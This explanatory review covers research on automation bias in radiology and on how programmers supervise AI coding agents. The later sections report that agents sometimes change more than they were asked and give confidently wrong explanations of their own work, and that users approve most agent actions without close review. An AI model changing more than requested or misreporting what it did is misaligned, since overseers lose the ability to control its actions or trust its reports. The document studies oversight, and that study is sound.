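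The study also does not show that ignoring the AI harmed patients, though in one case it may have led to an unnecessary callback. A radiologist called a woman back for more images because of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague then judged the spot harmless.

In all three departments, doctors made their own judgment before looking at the AI's answer, an order often recommended because of the flight-planning experiments. In two of the departments, they then made little use of the AI's answer.

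### Planting wrong advice

In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same images, usually with and without AI, and researchers compare their answers with a diagnosis established separately, such as by biopsy or years of follow-up. The researchers usually include a far higher share of cancers than doctors see in screening, because otherwise each reader would have to go through thousands of images to see a few cancers. They report sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers catch, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom readers clear.

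*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of correct (28) and wrong (12) suggestions.

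| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

The supposed AI was right 70 percent of the time, so the first two groups would have scored higher by copying it. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, only matched it. Woods had warned of this outcome in the 1980s, using his example of an imaginary computer consultant.

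However, the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the study does not show how they would have performed without one. A radiologist who gets 60 percent right without help would gain about 20 points from a correct suggestion and lose about 40 from a wrong one. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not necessarily mean a missed cancer. After ten correct suggestions in a row, the radiologists had little reason to be suspicious, like the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message.

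Dratsch suggested several safeguards in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. One was to show doctors how confident the AI is in each answer.

### Combining the AI's probability with one's own

An experiment from the same year shows that confidence levels may not be enough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists cases from a pool of 324 patients who had a chest X-ray at Stanford. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. They estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

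Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate was above 50 percent.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 percent, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4 percent.

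The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the probability was intermediate, and when the radiologist had been confident, usually correctly, that the condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the estimates:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

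A radiologist who combined the AI's evidence with their own judgment perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their judgment did not already include. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight (b was less than d) and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

In an invented example, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The AI's evidence comes from the same shadow and, taken by itself, would double the odds. A radiologist who treats it as independent arrives at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. But this counts the shadow twice, and the correct answer is still close to 67 percent. Giving the AI half weight (b = 0.5) results in 74 percent, which is also too high.

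Radiologists gave the AI too little weight here, which is compatible with the mammogram experiment, where they made many errors by following it. Giving any weight to a wrong rating does harm, and a doctor can follow some wrong advice while still making too little use of an AI that is usually right.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is better to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of those colleagues, and the cardiologist Eric Topol developed this idea further in 2025. RSNA described one arrangement in which the AI clears normal scans and passes only the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

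The technology in these experiments is out of date. The ratings in the first did not come from a working AI, and the chest X-ray algorithm in the second dates from 2019 and used only the image. An AI that also used the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The radiologists had studied 50 examples of the algorithm's output before they started, but they had no chance to learn its tendencies over months of use.

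### Where readers look

More recent reader studies have added eye tracking. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without a commercial AI. With the AI, the radiologists were better at giving cancers higher suspicion scores than healthy breasts. According to Hall (2025), the usual measure of this ability rose by 4 percent, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. The radiologists apparently ranked the cases better without changing many decisions.

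They also spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort if the AI has flagged the cancer, but if the AI has missed it, the radiologist spends less time looking where the cancer is.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then assessed the same cases with AI six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader caught 71 percent of these (about ten) without AI and 39 percent (five to six) with it.

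Eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations per second with AI in the cases with missed cancers, compared with 0.47 without it. This 6 percent drop is unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously caught. Some may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, much as some 747 pilots looked at the mode annunciation and did nothing. To check this, the researchers would need to report how long the readers looked at the tumour itself.

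Readers sometimes did better with the AI even when its advice was wrong. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. The AI marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so readers may have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in that mammogram on their own, but only two did with the AI.

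Everyone read the cases without AI first, so some of the changes could come from seeing them again. But practice or fatigue alone would not easily explain why readers did much worse on the cancers the AI had missed and better on the healthy cases it had marked. The size of the loss is harder to apply to real screening, because the researchers chose to include 14 cancers the AI had missed among the 40 in the set.

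### When no patient depends on the answer

A common objection to reader studies is that no patient is harmed if the doctor is wrong, so readers may try less hard or be less cautious about disagreeing with the AI than they would be with a real patient. They also know that a test set contains many cancers.

The best evidence on effort comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who found no discernible difference in accuracy between their participants and the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients. Offering some participants a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy made no significant difference either. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of mammogram test sets by 335 Australian radiologists and found that those who read at their own clinics did about as well as those who read at workshops. This suggests the setting matters little, but the readings in both places were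 tests that didn't affect any patient's care.

So radiologists seem to read about as carefully in experiments as at work, but this does not show that they treat an AI's advice the same way in both. The hospital's breast radiologists mostly ignored their AI, while those in the mammogram experiment often followed a wrong rating. The difference may have come from having real patients or from experience with the tool. The hospital's AI had been raising false alarms for years, while the supposed AI in the experiment had just been right ten times in a row.

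### Two years of everyday use

Hospital records can show how doctors respond to an AI when real patients depend on their decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI reported no clot, radiologists agreed 97 percent of the time. When it reported one, they disagreed in 30 percent of cases at first and in 12 percent by the second year.

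Radiologists' growing agreement with the AI could mean that they learned when to trust it, or that they stopped checking it. Either would increase agreement with a good AI, so researchers would need to know whether the alarms that radiologists stopped rejecting were correct. Patients' death rates did not change, although each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month. This is mildly reassuring, but death rates are a crude measure of misread scans.

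A study of 577,742 American mammograms measured cancer detection rather than agreement. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that with AI, 60 general radiologists detected cancer at a rate similar to that of 35 breast specialists. Axente (2026), in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, an article from the company that makes the system, reports that the general radiologists' adjusted rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations.

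This before-and-after study compared September 2021 to May 2022 with August to December 2022. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, such as the time since their last mammogram, but other things could have changed between the periods.

An earlier generation of detection software gives reason for caution. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) that American clinics widely adopted it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

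### Trials of a whole screening programme

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided the problem of comparing different periods by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the program determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and also helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

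*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. These include cancers that the radiologists could have seen but missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

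ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. In numbers of women, it is about 82 cancers against 93, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether AI was no worse than standard screening, and it clearly passed that test.

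AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and that specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. By these figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, but the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers diagnosed in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers found at screening would presumably have appeared later, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited.

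Unlike a reader study, a trial like this tests whether women do at least as well, with less work for radiologists, when a health service changes how it organises screening. It involves real patients, with cancer at its normal rate of about 8 per 1,000 women. But it cannot show how a radiologist reacts when the AI misses a tumour, because the AI's sorting, the number of readers and the marks on the image all changed together. Reader studies can isolate that reaction, but they cannot show how often it matters. Radiologists in the Swedish trial's AI group may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, and still have done better overall because it helped them find others.

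### When the AI is switched off

Neither kind of study shows how using AI for some time affects doctors' own ability. The most discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and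 in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The patients were slightly younger in the second period and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. A change in the doctors' workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each bowel more quickly, and the researchers had no data on how long they took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

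The results with the AI on also give reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but a change in patients or working conditions would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the doctors' own detection got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. If so, they add, randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened.

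Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Bainbridge argued that skills fade when people stop using them, but these doctors were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. After decades of practice, they are more likely to have become less watchful over three months than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The difference matters because a doctor could probably correct a lapse in attention faster than relearn a lost skill.

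Later studies have not confirmed the fall. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI.

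*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial that measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, the standard used by Norway's endoscopy registry. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a prospective trial, apparently the same one, found that doctors' skills neither improved nor declined.

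The Polish result is therefore a warning, and other researchers have not yet been able to reproduce it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors become worse at working without it. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to use AI and others to go without it for a year or more, then have all the doctors work without it and record how long each examination takes.

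## Programmers working with AI agents

Many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI, whereas the AI tools that radiologists use mark an image or give a probability. A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that can read and edit a project's files, run commands and test the results, sometimes for a long time without stopping. The programmer sets a goal, watches or waits, and checks the result, which makes this a form of supervisory control. Nearly all of this work happens on a computer, so researchers can record it in great detail.

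### A trial with the tools of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI made programmers faster at their own work. The researchers ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants wrote code for large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had worked on them for five years on average.

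Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each job. Setting the list beforehand mattered because developers in some other studies could seem more productive just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each and usually recorded their screens. When they could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using versions 3.5 and 3.7 of the AI model Claude Sonnet.

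The programmers forecast that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24 percent, and after the study they estimated that it had reduced it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 percent.

The developers could judge time fairly well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, and the researchers relied on the developers' own reports of hours worked to measure the slowdown. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A developer who reports a speed-up is therefore guessing how long the work would have taken without AI, whereas a pilot who reports an automation surprise is remembering an event.

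The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in intervals of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that AI made the work easier, which they may have mistaken for working faster, but the evidence for this was mixed.

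The slowdown itself has since ended. It came from early tools and from developers who knew their projects so well that an AI had little to add.

### Developers who will not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the estimates but considers those from the second trial unreliable.

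| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 who took part again | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main difficulty was finding developers willing to do half their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

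Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't change the rest. AI would save her 3 hours out of 20, or 15 percent. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. If people abandon the longest tasks, work without AI will look quicker than it is. METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate how much AI helped. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have refused because of the lower pay.

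The time a task takes has also become harder to measure. A developer may work on something else while an agent is busy, or run several agents at once, so an hour of work may be split among several tasks.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers can't withhold. But fixed tasks wouldn't draw on developers' knowledge of their own projects. METR could also have each developer work either always or never with AI, but even more people might refuse to take part. Waiting could make the problem worse, because if programmers lose skills they no longer use, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators, more and more of the people in a comparison group without AI will be out of practice.

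### Newer estimates of speed

Researchers have tried to estimate the time saved without asking anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time the staff had spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. The researcher treats these figures as a rough upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity is much lower.

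One reason is that people give agents work that they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method to study people who develop Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, based on the code they submitted. It points out that some of this code might not have been worth writing by hand, so some of the hours that AI appears to save may be hours that nobody would have spent.

METR (2026) tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher might, for example, build an interactive display of her data much faster than before, even though her project hardly needs one.

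METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gain.

Subtracting the 2025 error from the new answers would be a mistake. METR knows of no other study that both measured people's speed and asked them to estimate it, so nobody knows whether the error is typical or has changed. The newer evidence makes it likely that agents now save developers time on the tasks they choose to hand over, but it does not reliably measure how much.

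### Approvals and interruptions in usage logs

Software can record what its users do without an observer in the room. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from millions of interactions to examine, among other things, how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent stopped to ask for approval before each action, but users could switch on automatic approval.

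People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds later.

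Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and resembles what Sheridan called supervision. But users who switch to automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore rise after the switch even if users are watching less closely than before.

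Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more intervention regardless of the user's experience.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The figures cover people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who stayed rather than what they learned.

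The logs do not show how often users failed to step in when they should have, so they cannot rule out complacency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. If 3 of every 100 requests were harmful, a user who refused exactly those three would have the same approval rate as one who refused three at random.

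Experts could settle this by reading a sample of sessions, marking the actions that deserved a refusal, and checking whether users stopped them. But privacy is an obstacle. Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions and had Claude classify them, so they relied on Claude's judgement of how people supervise another copy of Claude.

Later logs will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic has since changed the default on several plans to a mode in which the agent works longer without interruption, so a high rate of automatic approval may now mean only that users kept the default. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, fewer than two per person on average, so it is better for comparing groups than for following how one person's habits change.

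### What developers check and what they skip

Interviews can explain some of the behavior recorded in the logs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They put their effort into instructions and plans beforehand and into reviewing the code afterwards.

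Developers often took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They trusted agents most on work they knew least about. One developer, using a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, read every line of a feature, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them.

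Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers rather than only interviewing them. The developers spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, thinking aloud, and then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agent. The researchers used the results to revise Sheridan's account of supervisory control. They added a stage called "Wait", in which the developer leaves the agent alone and does other work or, in one developer's case, watches YouTube. They also separated reviewing finished work from monitoring work in progress.

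The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, so naturally the diagrams resemble his scheme. The diagrams are more convincing as evidence where they differ from it.

A developer who waits to check an agent's work is not necessarily complacent, because they can still check the code before anyone uses it, whereas a driver who looks away cannot undo a crash. But some of an agent's actions, such as deleting data, take effect immediately and may leave no trace in the finished code.

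People who carefully review the code an agent writes are evidently not always careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about both. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. That criterion is easy to meet, since the share for any single type was between 21 and 36 percent. The survey could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

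Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who were unaware of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Without that adjustment, it might have simply reflected heavy users both hearing about more problems and approving more actions.

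The survey also supports Bainbridge's argument that automation can leave people with harder work. Half of the developers said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

Surveys like this now risk being filled in by AI. The researchers received 583 submissions and excluded most of them, usually because the respondent had finished too quickly. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. Another gave an answer that began, "A strong survey response would be:". Less obvious AI responses may still be in the data.

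### A task with a hidden flaw

The survey could not show what people fail to notice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a task containing a trap, much as researchers had done with pilots and flight planners. The participants were data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, five of each, from one large technology company. They all used the same agent and model, and thought aloud as they worked.

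Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring test, for which applicants had several days. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants or their agents had to invent a substitute for that record. Without guidance, the agents tended to build the substitute from the same information they then used to make the predictions.

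For example, an agent might label every employee who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from working hours. The model's predictions will match the labels nearly every time, but it will have learned nothing about who actually leaves.

Ma and colleagues graded the work for completeness and validity, and asked each person five questions about the data and the model. They also used the recordings to rate, from one to five, how much of the decision-making each person had kept. Before the task, participants had rated their own expertise in data science and their trust in AI.

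Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 built one with the flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. The researchers counted four of those 11 as experts.

Experts scored 51 percent on the questions about their work and novices 22 percent, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of the most hands-off experts gave the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Across all participants, people who made more of the decisions themselves understood their work better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it (−0.59). For example, one designer who sent only two prompts completed every part of the task but scored zero for understanding.

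The time limit probably made this conflict worse. Someone who spends 20 of 30 minutes exploring the data has little time left to finish, but a careful worker with several days might be able to explore the data and still finish.

People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), although their work was no better. The study provides little evidence on whether distrust protects experts, because only one of the eight experts had low trust. With 20 people, all these correlations are imprecise.

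The novices delegated more than they had said they would, by about one level on the five-level scale, while the experts' answers were about right on average. The question was about their usual work, though, and a designer facing an unfamiliar data analysis may have had little choice but to delegate.

The researchers had a language model draft the grades, then checked them against each person's work. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores, mostly those for the validity of the predictive model, where the language model had sometimes missed the same flaw.

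### Studying a machine that keeps changing

Research on coding agents goes out of date much faster than research on pilots, which can stay useful for decades, as Sarter and Woods's work on vertical navigation has. Dhanorkar and colleagues published their interviews in June 2026, almost a year after holding them. By then, developers who rarely watched agents do small tasks in 2025 may have been giving them much larger ones.

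Users have a similar problem. A developer who has learned where one agent tends to fail may find that the next version fails somewhere else, so trust that was well calibrated can become too high or too low.

Researchers can give every participant the same model, as Ma and colleagues did, but then the results may apply only to that model. They can also measure the same people again, as METR did with ten of its original developers. But the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the tools between METR's two trials, so it cannot attribute the difference in results to better AI. METR also wants to repeat its survey with the same respondents, which would let it compare their forecasts with what they later report.

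Coding agents also have no fixed list of modes. They have some settings, such as whether to ask for approval, but these do not determine how an agent will carry out a request, which can vary each time the same request is made. A model checker like Rushby's needs exact rules for the machine, and nobody can write such rules for an agent. Researchers also find it harder to give every participant the same failure. In the study with the hidden flaw, four of the 15 models did not contain it, though only two participants had noticed the flaw or deliberately avoided it.

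The closest equivalent to mode confusion is a developer's mistaken belief about how the agent has understood the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they had asked it to. Researchers could adapt Endsley's method by pausing the work, asking the developer what the agent is doing and which files it has changed, and comparing the answers with the log.

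Unlike a flight computer, an agent can answer a pilot's classic question, "Why did it do that?", but the answer may be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent's explanations were wrong about 10 percent of the time and that its confident tone gave no warning. The true figure could be higher, since the developer could count only the errors he or she had discovered. Asking the agent to check itself is not a dependable remedy. In the study with the hidden flaw, two novices did a version of this, and both completed the task without noticing the flaw.

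These explanations can also mislead researchers. A developer who describes what an agent did may be sincerely repeating the agent's own summary, just as the pilots sincerely remembered signs of an engine fire. To catch such mistakes, researchers need a record of the commands the agent ran and the files it changed.
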